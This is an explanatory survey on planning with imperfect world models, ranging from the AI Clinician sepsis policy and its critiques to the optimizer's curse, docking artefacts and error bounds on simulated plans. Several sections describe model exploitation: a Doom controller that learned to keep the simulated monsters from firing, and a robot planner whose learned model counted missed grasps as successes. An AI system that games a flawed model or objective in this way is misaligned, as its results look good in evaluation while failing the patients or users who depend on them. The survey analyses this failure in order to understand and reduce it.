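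To build these merged models, the researchers first solved each problem in full. Nobody can do that for sepsis, because the optimal action values are what the planner is supposed to find. A modeller could instead merge states with similar rewards and transition probabilities, which can be estimated from data, but the guarantee is then far weaker. For a problem with 400 states, such as the office robot's, with e = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives an upper bound of more than 7,000 on a loss that cannot exceed 10.

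Merging states is completely safe under a stricter condition. In *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options*, Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris (2024) consider actions that can last several time steps. They prove that a coarse model predicts the future as well as the fine one if and only if the coarse state contains everything needed to predict each action's effect and to tell whether the action is possible. For a patient, the merged state and the dose would have to predict the next few hours as well as the full medical record does.

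### From hospital records to a dosing policy

Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Besides treating the infection, doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. They disagree on how much of each to give and when. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a program that learned a dosing policy from past cases.

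The researchers started with 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and used four-fifths of them to build the model. For each patient, they took up to 72 hours of data on 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and divided it into four-hour periods. A clustering algorithm sorted these periods into 750 groups with similar measurements, and each group became a state. Two more states represent death and discharge.

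Each action combines a dose of fluids with a dose of vasopressors. The researchers divided each treatment's doses into five levels, from none to the highest quarter of doses that doctors had given, which makes 25 combinations. For each state and combination, they counted how often patients moved to each of the other states, and turned the counts into probabilities.

The resulting table has about 14 million entries. The training data contain fewer than 250,000 four-hour periods, or about 13 for each state-action pair. To avoid relying on very rare events, the team left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times and let the planner choose only treatments that doctors gave fairly often.

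The reward is 100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The discount factor is 0.99, so that late deaths count almost as much as early ones. Starting from a random policy, the planner repeatedly calculated the policy's value in the model and switched to better actions until no switch helped. The team did all this 500 times with different clusterings and kept the model whose policy scored best, by a cautious estimate, on the Boston patients they had held back. (The next section deals with the risks of picking the best of many candidates.)

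At this discount factor, the bound of Abel and colleagues gives a useful guarantee only if action values within a state differ by less than 0.01 points on the 200-point scale. For every possible dose, patients in the same state would need survival chances within about 0.005 percentage points of each other. It is unlikely that any grouping of intensive-care patients comes close to this. A bound designed for short episodes would be less strict, since the records average only about 14 steps.

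The final test used 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units in the United States. Komorowski and colleagues estimated the value of the doctors' treatment at 56.9 and that of the AI policy at 84.5. The policy gave less fluid than the doctors did and used vasopressors 30 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for the doctors. Deaths were least common among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Komorowski and colleagues called for prospective trials, in which doctors would use the system on new patients. Wighton was less cautious in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, a news article from Imperial College London, and wrote that the system "was found to predict the best treatment strategy for patients".

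### When a state hides how ill the patients are

Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, who are also more likely to die. If a state mixes mild and severe cases, the treatment can appear to cause the deaths. Statisticians call severity a confounder because it affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

Suppose one state contains 1,000 mild and 1,000 severe cases, and a drug lowers the risk of death from 10 to 5 per cent in mild cases and from 60 to 50 per cent in severe ones. Doctors give it to a tenth of the mild patients and nine-tenths of the severe ones. The records would then look like this (all numbers invented):

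| | Mild cases | Severe cases | Everyone in the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 5 of 100 die | 450 of 900 die | 455 of 1,000 die (45.5%) |
| Untreated | 90 of 900 die | 60 of 100 die | 150 of 1,000 die (15%) |

The merged model contains only the last column. It predicts that withholding the drug from everyone would reduce deaths to 15 per cent, so the planner withholds it. In fact 35 per cent would die, compared with 27.5 per cent if everyone received the drug. Withholding treatment is a false solution, and more records of the same kind would only increase the planner's statistical confidence in it.

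The same numbers can make a harmful drug look good. If we swap the labels "treated" and "untreated", the table describes a drug that raises the risk of death in both groups but that doctors give mainly to mild cases. The merged model would recommend the drug to everyone.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues saw something similar with real data in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), published several months before the AI Clinician paper, which three of them also co-wrote. When they applied a standard learning algorithm to sepsis records, it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment, which had rarely been tried, above the treatments with known bad results.

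Restricting the AI Clinician to common treatments reduces this danger. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended dose more than 5 per cent of the time. But the restriction does not remove confounding. In the invented table, half of all patients go untreated, so withholding the drug would count as a common treatment.

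Komorowski and colleagues also tested how well the model fits the data by simulating 2.5 million patients under the doctors' own policy. In the simulation, 22.47 per cent died, compared with 22.5 per cent of the real patients. This close match is weak evidence that the model can predict what would happen under a different policy. The invented state would pass the same test, because its predictions go wrong only when the planner changes who gets the drug. Half its patients receive the drug and half do not, so the merged model predicts that (45.5 + 15)/2, or 30.25 per cent, will die, which is exactly the share that did.

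Splitting the state by severity would fix the invented example. With real data, the modeller first has to know which differences matter, and Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can show that the records include every confounder. The modeller can also lose recorded facts when summarising a patient's history. To predict the response to a vasopressor, for example, the model might need the last dose, the total so far or every dose separately.

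The choice of groups also makes a large difference. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and then repeated the clustering four times from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only about 26 per cent of treatment choices. When they used 200 clusters, agreement with the original policy fell to about 14 per cent. Policies that picked among the 25 options at random would agree 4 per cent of the time. At most one of two conflicting recommendations can be the best for a given patient, so many of these choices must have reflected the grouping and not the patients. (How to choose a better grouping is a question for a later section.)

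Giving a planner too few actions also causes errors. When Gottesman and colleagues let an algorithm decide only whether to put a patient on a breathing tube, it chose the tube noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and the tube was the only treatment it could choose. The overuse disappeared once the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to the options.

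### Scoring a policy on patients it never treated

Komorowski and colleagues could not ethically try an untested policy on patients, so they estimated its value from past cases using weighted importance sampling. For each four-hour step of a patient's treatment, they divided the probability that the AI policy would give the recorded dose by the probability that the doctors would. They multiplied these ratios together to get the patient's weight. The estimate therefore depends mostly on patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends.

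Few records match a policy at every step. If doctors and the policy agreed half the time, independently at each step, only about one in 16,000 14-step records would match throughout. The team had held back only 3,417 Boston patients. They therefore assumed that the policy would follow its own recommendation 99 per cent of the time and give some other dose the other 1 per cent. This gives every record some weight, but a patient with several mismatches has almost no influence on the result.

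Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in most of the original paper's 500 models, a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the doctors. This happened because the no-drug policy's score depends almost entirely on patients who received neither drug, and they were mostly the healthiest. Jeter and colleagues argue that the AI policy benefits in the same way. The doctors' score includes every patient who died despite good care, while the AI policy's score largely leaves out those whom it would have treated differently.

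Komorowski and colleagues accept this explanation for the no-drug policy but not for their own. They argue that a strong bias towards healthy patients would have led the AI Clinician to recommend no drugs, but it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. This shows that the policy does more than leave patients alone. However, its score could still leave out many of the hardest cases if it disagrees with doctors most on those. Jeter and colleagues also overreach when they suggest that the program learned to avoid difficult patients to escape the penalty for their deaths. The weights play no part in planning and affected the final policy only when the team chose among the 500 models.

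Gottesman and colleagues tried several ways of scoring a policy learned from 750 clusters. They give a rule of thumb for converting scores into death rates:

value ≈ γᵀ × (100 − 200m)

Here T is the average number of steps and m is the share of patients who die. In the data, 21 per cent of patients died, so the doctors' treatment should score about 30. A score of about 50 would mean that nobody dies. The learned policy scored 70 in its own model. One estimate that relied partly on the model also put the policy ahead of the doctors, but an estimate that did not use the model showed no advantage.

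For the AI Clinician, with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 14 steps, the rule converts the doctors' 56.9 into a death rate of about 17 per cent, close to the 16.4 per cent who actually died in hospital. It converts the AI policy's 84.5 into a death rate of between 1 and 2 per cent. This calculation is rough, because the average number of steps comes from the Boston data, but such a low figure is hard to believe. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to the AI Clinician's recommendations, is optimistic about such systems, yet it cites a possible fall in deaths only from around 13 per cent to around 5.

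Deaths were also least common when doctors gave the doses the model recommended, but differences in severity that the model doesn't capture could explain this too. A patient who keeps getting worse may receive far more of a drug than the model recommends, and is more likely to die whatever the dose.

### What happens within four hours

A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within a single four-hour step. For each step, the AI Clinician's data contain the average of most measurements but the highest dose of vasopressor. Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure is 80 for three and a half hours and 45 for half an hour (invented figures), and doctors give a vasopressor during the drop. The average is about 76, well above the usual target of 65, so the record shows a patient with normal pressure who received a vasopressor. Jeter and colleagues warn that a planner could learn from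 such records to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them.

The four-hour step also excludes good plans. Vasopressors work almost at once, and a doctor may adjust the dose as soon as the patient's blood pressure drops. The planner cannot express "raise the dose when the pressure falls below 65", because it must choose one dose level for the whole step. This matters most for patients whose condition changes fastest.

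Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the AI Clinician with one-hour steps, using 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. They show one patient whose blood pressure stayed below 65 for hours while their program recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues reply that this was a different model, trained on a much smaller and sicker group, and that a single unusual patient proves nothing. They are right that we can learn little about the AI Clinician from this example, but it does suggest that shorter steps are not enough to produce sensible doses.

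Komorowski and colleagues concede that their four-hour step is "quite coarse" and describe it as a compromise between the available data and the ability to follow sudden changes. They had excluded 331 of the 459 intensive care units in their test database, mostly because these did not record drugs often enough, and shorter steps would need even more frequent records. Shorter steps would also weaken the guarantee for merged states. To look equally far ahead in one-hour steps, the planner would need a discount factor of about 0.9975, which would make the bound of Abel and colleagues about 16 times larger for the same e.

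The two teams also disagree about the reward. Jeter and colleagues want to reward the planner partly for keeping blood pressure normal, so that it learns the drugs' short-term effects. Komorowski and colleagues answer that treatments that improve such measurements sometimes worsen survival. Extra fluid, for example, can raise blood pressure now and damage organs later. This is a good reason to judge the policy by survival, but a planner can optimize for long-term survival and still use a model detailed enough to predict the next hour.

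### Later planners and tests with doctors

Later researchers changed parts of the design. *A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm for sepsis* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the core algorithm with a neural-network method designed for continuous actions, such as exact doses. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) built a reward from the main causes of death and the indicators in treatment guidelines, and proposed a new way to score policies on past patients. *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* (Bologheanu, Kapral and colleagues, 2023) applied the approach to a different class of drug. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (Lu, Shahn and colleagues) examined how sensitive a neural-network sepsis planner is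 to its designers' choices.

These changes address real weaknesses. For instance, a continuous dose scale allows doses between the AI Clinician's 25 options. But a better algorithm or reward cannot recover unrecorded information about how sick a patient was, and a new scoring method still has to use data from patients whose doctors chose treatments for reasons the data may not include.

A prospective trial would avoid that problem, because researchers could assign treatments at random. Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the AI Clinician needed prospective testing and was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* argues that recommendations matter only if clinicians act on them, and that it is an open question whether doctors do better with the system than without it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) also study how AI advice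 affects treatment choices in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. A doctor who can see that a patient is much sicker than others in the same state may reject a bad recommendation, but only if the signs are visible at the bedside and the doctor trusts them more than the computed dose.

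## Why a wider search finds more false solutions

The AI Clinician's policy was chosen from 500 candidates by their scores. Even if all 500 had been equally good, their scores would have differed by chance. If the errors are independent, the highest of 500 such scores is on average about three standard errors too high, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in one score. Cautious scoring and a test on a second database reduced this problem.

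A planner makes the same kind of choice when it searches a world model, but usually among many more candidates and without a second database. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) describes TD-MPC2, a program that controls simulated robots by planning in a learned model. Before every step, TD-MPC2 evaluates 512 candidate action sequences in each of six rounds.

### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, show that whoever picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if no estimate is biased. The proof is short. Suppose plan i has a true value μᵢ, and the model gives it the score Vᵢ = μᵢ + eᵢ, where the error eᵢ is zero on average. Let w be the plan with the highest score and b the plan with the highest true value. Then

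E[V_w] ≥ E[V_b] = μ_b ≥ E[μ_w]

The first step holds because the winner's score is never lower than b's. The second holds because b does not depend on the errors, so its error averages zero. The third holds because no plan is truly worth more than b. The winner's average score is therefore at least as high as its average true value, and strictly higher whenever errors can change which plan wins.

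*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias for data-based decisions in general and relates it to overfitting, in which a statistical model fits random noise in its data and then predicts new cases badly.

The size of the bias depends on how many plans the planner compares. The table gives averages for three invented cases with independent, normally distributed errors. In the first case, every plan is worth 0 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. In the second, the true values vary as much as the errors do. The third is like the second, except that one plan in 1,000 has an error drawn from a distribution ten times as wide.

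| Plans compared | All worth 0: winner's score | Values vary: winner's score | Values vary: winner's true value | Rare large errors: winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

In the first case, a wider search raises the winning plan's score without finding a better plan. The score rises slowly, and would reach only about 6 even with a billion plans.

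In the second case, true values and errors contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so the winner's true value is on average half its score. More generally, a plan's true value is on average s²/(s² + t²) times its score, where s is the standard deviation of the true values and t that of the errors. If t is three times s, the winner is worth on average only a tenth of its score.

### When searching further still pays

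The second case also shows that a wider search can be worthwhile even though the winning plan falls further short of its score. Between 10 and 10,000 plans, the true value and the illusory part of the score each grow from 1.1 to 2.7. A planner meant to find the best plan should therefore keep searching as long as doing so takes little computation. Anyone deciding whether the winning plan is good enough to use should first halve its score.

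*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper about choosing among treatments in randomised experiments, distinguishes overestimating the chosen treatment from regret, the loss from not having chosen the best one. It shows that the best correction depends on which of these problems the decision-maker cares about.

Disappointment and regret can differ a lot. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives new figures for three options and errors with a standard deviation of 1. When the options have the same true value, the expected disappointment is 0.85, but there is no regret because every choice is equally good. When their values are one unit apart, the planner picks the best option 73 per cent of the time and the disappointment is 0.54. When they are three units apart, it picks the best option 98 per cent of the time and the disappointment falls to 0.07, so the curse is mild when one plan is far better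 than the rest.

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the scores with Bayesian statistics, which combines each score with what is known about plans in general. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog whose author published a similar paper in 2007, that paper and Smith and Winkler's both use hierarchical analysis, which can estimate the spread of the true values from all the scores together. For example, if the scores have a variance of 2 and the errors are known to have a variance of 1, the true values must account for the remaining 1.

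This adjustment can change which plan is chosen only when some scores are less reliable than others. If all scores are equally reliable, it shrinks them in proportion and the same plan still scores highest. Suppose the true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A plan that scores 5 with an error variance of 1 is worth 2.5 on average, while a plan that scores 8 with an error variance of 9 is worth only 0.8.

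Rare large errors can make a wider search harmful. In the third case, a search of 100 plans usually includes no badly misjudged plan. A search of 10,000 includes about ten, and about 95 per cent of the time the planner picks one of them, which scores around 15 but is worth about as much as a random plan. The planner would do best to stop after a few hundred plans. If it accounted for how often such errors occur, it could safely keep searching, because it would choose a plan that scores 5, worth more than 2 on average, over one that scores 15, worth about 0.15. But the modeller would need to know how the model fails, and often learns this only after plans have failed.

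These calculations also assume that the errors are independent and favour no particular plan, which isn't true of errors caused by omissions. The coarse tumour model in the first section leaves out resistant cells, so it overrates every plan that relies on continuous treatment. This error is present in every search, so a planner can find such a plan without relying on chance.

*Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world*, a forum post about AI agents, gives an example from chess. When two strong programs play each other, both sometimes estimate that they have a small advantage. Each steers towards positions it rates highly, so the game tends to reach positions where their estimates disagree. The post argues that an agent searching deeply in its own model may similarly find a plan that works only there. It offers no measurements. One reader objected that people and companies improve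 things with very imperfect models, mostly by trial and error. This objection is fair where failures do little harm and people notice them quickly.

### A game in which the monsters stopped firing

The best-known experiment on this problem is in Ha and Schmidhuber's *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). It uses a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player, who must dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and the task counts as solved if the average score over 100 attempts is above 750.

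Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rounds of random play. One neural network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers. A second, with about 1.7 million parameters, learned to predict the next set of numbers and whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a much smaller controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely in this second network instead of the real game. The algorithm tried 64 versions of the controller at a time and built on the best.

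In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that prevented the model's monsters from firing in some rounds. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made the fireball disappear. Neither is possible in the real game. This is an example of model exploitation, in which a planner or learning algorithm uses a model's errors to do better in the model and so does worse in the world.

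Ha and Schmidhuber suggest two reasons. The model had learned only from random play, so its predictions were unreliable in situations that random play rarely reaches. The controller also received the second network's internal state as input. They compare this to letting a player see the game engine's memory, which makes it easier to find ways to manipulate the engine.

As a remedy, they made the model noisier. The second network predicts a range of possible next images, and a setting called the temperature controls how much the choice among them varies. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested it in the real game:

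| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, which is more than either of the two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model. Noise helps because a trick that depends on the model's exact response stops working when the response varies. Too much noise makes the model so hard that the controller learns less, although its results in the real game were much more consistent at a noise setting of 1.30 than at 1.15.

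The lowest setting, 0.10, causes a different fault from the fireball trick. The model's monsters never fire, whatever the player does, because the network can no longer switch from a scene without fireballs to one with them. Almost any policy gets a nearly perfect score, so the controller has nothing to exploit or learn.

Ha and Schmidhuber could not have chosen the best temperature from scores in the model, because the highest scores came with the worst results in the real game. They could compare the settings in the real game because a few hundred more rounds of Doom were easy to run. A hospital could not choose a noise setting by testing five drug policies on patients and comparing survival.

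*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the experiment under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game". The experiment is now dated, as its networks were small and its model learned from a single batch of random play. In *World Models* (2018), a longer version of the paper, Ha and Schmidhuber already propose handling harder tasks by letting the trained controller collect new data, improving the model with it and repeating the process.

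### Missed grasps and gaps in walls

Much newer models have similar faults. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) trained a planner called RP1 to control a simulated robot arm that picks up a cube and puts it in a given place. RP1 starts with a simple plan and revises it several times. After each revision, it runs the plan through a learned world model and uses the predicted result to decide what to change.

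Sommer and Schilling tested RP1 with two world models. With one of them, it succeeded in 92.7 per cent of attempts when the goal was 25 steps away, while an arm that did nothing would have succeeded in 56 per cent. Among the failures, they found plans in which the gripper missed the cube but the model predicted that the cube would stick to the arm. They conclude that no improvement in search can fix this, because a missed grasp counts as a success in the model. They reduced the problem by retraining the model on failed attempts, which a later section covers.

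This experiment confirms that a planner can exploit a recent model, but it doesn't show that more search makes things worse. RP1's success rate rose with up to eight revisions and then stayed about the same. A standard planner that ran 9,000 imagined attempts for each decision, compared with RP1's nine, had a lower success rate of 74 to 80 per cent. But it also searched in a different way, so the difference could have other causes. Sommer and Schilling did not vary how much the other planners searched.

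*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates the problem with a planned maze route that reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven by passing through a wall. Its world models of mazes, each trained on 500 recorded moves, predicted between 84 and 88 per cent of moves correctly. A missing wall can only shorten the shortest route, so a planner looking for that route tends to use such errors. An error that adds a wall may exclude the best route.

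Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured errors in the models but not how often planners used those errors. They also describe a real robotaxi that kept driving with a pedestrian trapped underneath because it had failed to model that the person was there. The case shows how much harm an omission can do, but it is weak evidence about search because the car could have made this mistake without comparing many plans.

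According to *RENEW*, exploitation in practice occurs mostly where the model is uncertain because it has little data. Planning can easily reach these regions. Spieler and Behnke note that a planner may query the model about combinations of states and actions that never occurred in training, and they cite a finding that TD-MPC2 overestimates the value of its plans. Their own planner therefore subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each plan's score, which is a form of pessimism discussed in a later section. It also evaluates only five candidate sequences per step.

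### Why imperfect models reverse some rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that even a very careful modeller can almost never avoid exploitation entirely when the planner can choose from a rich set of policies. Exploitation here again means that two models rank some pair of policies in opposite order.

The theorem concerns policies that choose actions with certain probabilities, such as treating a patient with a large tumour 80 per cent of the time. It requires the set of available policies to include at least one policy together with all its close neighbours, meaning every policy that results from slightly changing its probabilities. In any such set, two models reverse the order of some pair unless one of these exceptions applies:

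- one model gives every policy the same value, as the Doom model almost did at the lowest temperature;
- both models rank all the policies in the same order.

The reason is geometric, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a policy consists of two numbers, the probability p of treating a large tumour and the probability q of treating a small one. Near some policy, the model's predicted value rises by 3 per unit of p and 1 per unit of q, while the true value rises by 1 and 3 respectively. Raising p by 0.1 and lowering q by 0.2 then changes the predicted value by 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1 and the true value by 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, so the new policy scores higher in the model but is worse in the world.

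We can think of each model's value as the height of a landscape over all possible policies. If the two landscapes have different directions of steepest ascent at some point, some step from there leads uphill in one and downhill in the other. To avoid such a reversal, the two directions must agree wherever both landscapes slope. The paper proves that the two models must then rank all policies identically. This difficult part of the proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its probabilities, so its behaviour in a small region determines its behaviour everywhere.

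Restricting the planner to good policies doesn't help, because the theorem also holds for the set of all policies whose value is within a fixed distance of the best, however small. It also holds for policies that almost always choose the same action in a given state.

When the planner has only a finite list of policies, such as ten fixed drug schedules, two different models may agree on the order of every pair. However, the paper found no simple condition that guarantees such models exist for a given task. In this respect models are harder to make safe than rewards, because a finite list of policies has a simplified reward that ranks no pair in the wrong order, except in some degenerate cases.

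The theorem has narrower practical implications than its title suggests. It covers only problems with finitely many states and actions, and it proves only that a reversed pair exists. A planner may not choose the worse policy of the pair, and the same policy may still be best in both the model and the world. The reversals can also be tiny. If the true value in the example rose by 3 for each unit of p and by 1.1 for each unit of q, raising p by 0.1 and lowering q by 0.28 would still reverse the order, but the model's value would rise by only 0.02 and the true value would fall by 0.008, a loss that would hardly matter to a patient.

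The paper acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to be a safety problem, so it also defines a weaker kind of exploitation that ignores reversals below a chosen size. It then calculates how far ahead a planner can look without risking a larger reversal. The next section explains that result.

### Molecules that fit only in the computer

Drug discovery researchers have measured what happens when a search grows. A docking program starts with a three-dimensional model of a protein involved in a disease. It places a candidate molecule in the protein's binding site in many positions and scores how well it fits. Chemists then make and test some of the best-scoring molecules. To score billions of molecules, the program has to simplify. For example, it typically holds the protein more or less rigid and approximates the surrounding water.

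Chemists used to dock a few million molecules that suppliers had in stock. They can now choose from billions that suppliers have never made but could make on request. In *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023) found that the best scores kept improving as libraries grew, by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in size. But the number of artefacts also grew. These are rare molecules that score extremely well because of a gap in the scoring method, not because they fit the protein. The type of artefact varied from protein to protein, but some artefacts could be expected for any protein.

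Artefacts can fill the top of the ranking as a library grows. Suppose one molecule in a million outscores every genuine candidate because of a gap in the model. A library of 3 million contains about three of these artefacts, which take up only three places if a laboratory tests the top 100. A library of 3 billion contains about 3,000, so all of the top 100 are artefacts. The larger library also contains a thousand times as many good molecules, but the laboratory tests none of them.

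In practice, artefacts do not crowd out all other molecules, and Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet report that simple precautions can limit the artefacts' effect. One general approach is to score the top molecules again with a different method, because a molecule that benefits from a flaw in one method will often score badly with another. This only works if the two methods have different flaws.

A later study suggests that larger libraries have been worth searching. Liu, Mailhot and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening*, docked 1.7 billion molecules against AmpC, a bacterial enzyme that breaks down some antibiotics, and tested 1,521 of them in the laboratory. In an earlier search, researchers docked 99 million molecules and tested 44. The share of tested molecules that worked was about twice as high in the larger search, and the best ones were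 more potent.

This comparison is less certain than it looks because the earlier search tested so few molecules. When Liu and colleagues drew smaller samples from their 1,521 results, the success rate varied widely in samples of a few dozen molecules and stabilized only with several hundred. Their evidence about the docking scores is stronger. Molecules with better scores were more likely to bind, and earlier large tests on two other proteins showed the same pattern.

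Docking scores for these proteins resemble the second case in the table more than the third. The top molecules are worse than their scores suggest, and most of those tested still fail, but a better score is still a reason to expect a better molecule. Laboratories can also tolerate many false solutions, because a molecule that doesn't bind in a test tube wastes time and money but harms no patient. A search that produces four failures for every success can therefore still be a good way to start looking for a drug.

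## How model error grows with the length of a plan

A docking program predicts a single event, whether a molecule binds to a protein. A plan for a robot or a patient has many steps, and the model predicts the result of each step from its prediction of the previous one, so errors accumulate. Suppose the model has a 1 per cent chance of error at each step, independent of the other steps. The chance that a simulated run of 100 steps contains no error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. With 300 steps it is about 5 per cent. For 90 per cent of 100-step runs to be free of errors, the chance of error at each step would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent.

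Researchers call this compounding error. The calculation assumes that the model is as reliable after a mistake as before it, which is often untrue.

### Predictions from states that never occur

As the Doom experiment showed, a learned model is unreliable in situations missing from its training data. A wrong prediction can produce a simulated state that never occurs in the world, and the model then has to predict the next step from that state.

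*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) illustrates this with a simple game. The player moves a spaceship along the bottom of the screen and shoots at three targets, each with a bullseye that slides back and forth. The model predicts every pixel from the current image alone, so it cannot predict which way a bullseye in the middle of its target will move, but it can predict everything else perfectly.

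Talvitie examines the version of this model with the lowest possible one-step error. In a simulated run, the model draws a bullseye wrongly in the second image. The result looks like no training image, so the model makes more mistakes in the third, and the targets tend to vanish within a few steps. In the real game, a hit earns at least 10 points and firing a bullet loses only 1, but in the model most shots have nothing to hit. An error in the bullseye, a detail that hardly matters to good plans, thus causes the model to exclude them.

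Another model of the same kind makes the same mistakes when it starts from a real image, but it predicts sensibly from a flawed image, so its errors stay small. In 2014, Talvitie proposed training such a model by running it alongside the real game and teaching it to predict the next real state from its own flawed prediction of the current one. In a later paper, he proved that error measured this way is a better guide to planning performance than ordinary one-step error. The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic and that the simulated actions do not depend on the state.

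The training method can penalise an accurate model when outcomes depend partly on chance. If a real coin lands heads and the simulated coin lands tails, the method counts this as a mistake even if the model is perfect. It would also penalise an accurate medical model, because patients' responses to a drug vary in ways no model can fully predict.

Other researchers responded to compounding error by keeping simulated runs short. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, trained a policy on runs simulated by a learned model. Each run started from a state the agent had actually visited and lasted only a few steps, so errors had little time to build up.

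### How wrong a policy's predicted value can be

Kearns and Singh proved the standard result on this question, the simulation lemma, in 2002. It limits how far a policy's value in the model can be from its value in the world. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, restate it for rewards between 0 and 1. In the notation of the first section, it says that for every policy π

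|J_model(π) − J_world(π)| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)²

Here ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward of any step, and δ, the per-step error, is the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. Lobel and Parr's symbol for transition error stands for 2δ. As before, γ is the discount factor and 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon.

The first term adds up the reward errors over the effective horizon. The second covers transition errors. At each step, the model assigns up to a share δ of the probability to the wrong states, and each error can affect all later reward, worth up to 1/(1 − γ). The second term therefore grows with the square of the effective horizon.

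Lobel and Parr show that this overcounts. It adds a new share δ at every step, so over a long run it can assign more than 100 per cent of the probability to the wrong states. They instead track the share of probability on which the model and the world still agree. After t steps this is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ, which gives the same 37 per cent for 100 steps with a 1 per cent error. The tight form of the lemma follows:

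|J_model(π) − J_world(π)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

The first term is the highest value that any policy can have. The second is the value of a run that earns 1 − ε_R at every step until the first wrong transition and nothing afterwards. With exact rewards and a per-step error of 0.01, the two forms give these limits:

| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Limit in the original lemma | Limit in the tight form |
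|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

No general formula can give a smaller maximum error than the tight form, because some models reach that maximum. In an invented example with the same structure as Lobel and Parr's, a patient earns 1 point for each month in remission. The model predicts that remission lasts forever, but 1 per cent of patients actually relapse each month and never recover. With a discount factor of 0.99, the policy is worth 100 points in the model and about 50 in reality.

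As with merged states, a planner that follows the model's best policy can lose up to twice the limit.

When the only reward comes at the end, the calculation is simpler. The predicted chance of any final outcome can be wrong by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ, where δ is the error per step and t is the number of steps. The AI Clinician's records average about 14 steps, so an error of 1 per cent per step could shift a predicted survival rate by up to 13 percentage points, more than half the death rate in its data.

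### The safe horizon

A planner with a rich set of policies can almost never avoid every reversal in their ranking, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the tight lemma to calculate how far ahead the planner can look without risking a large one. Let τ be the largest reversal that the modeller will tolerate. A reversal exceeds τ if one policy scores more than τ above another in the model but more than τ below it in the world.

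For that to happen, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2τ, so at least one of them must exceed τ. If the lemma limits every error to τ, no such pair exists. Setting the tight limit equal to τ, with exact rewards, and solving for the effective horizon gives the safe horizon:

H = ½ [(1 + τ) + √((1 − τ)² + 4τ/δ)]

If the modeller tolerates a reversal of 1, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. A per-step error of 0.01 then allows an effective horizon of 1 + 10 = 11. Reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends the horizon to 1 + 100 = 101, about nine times as long.

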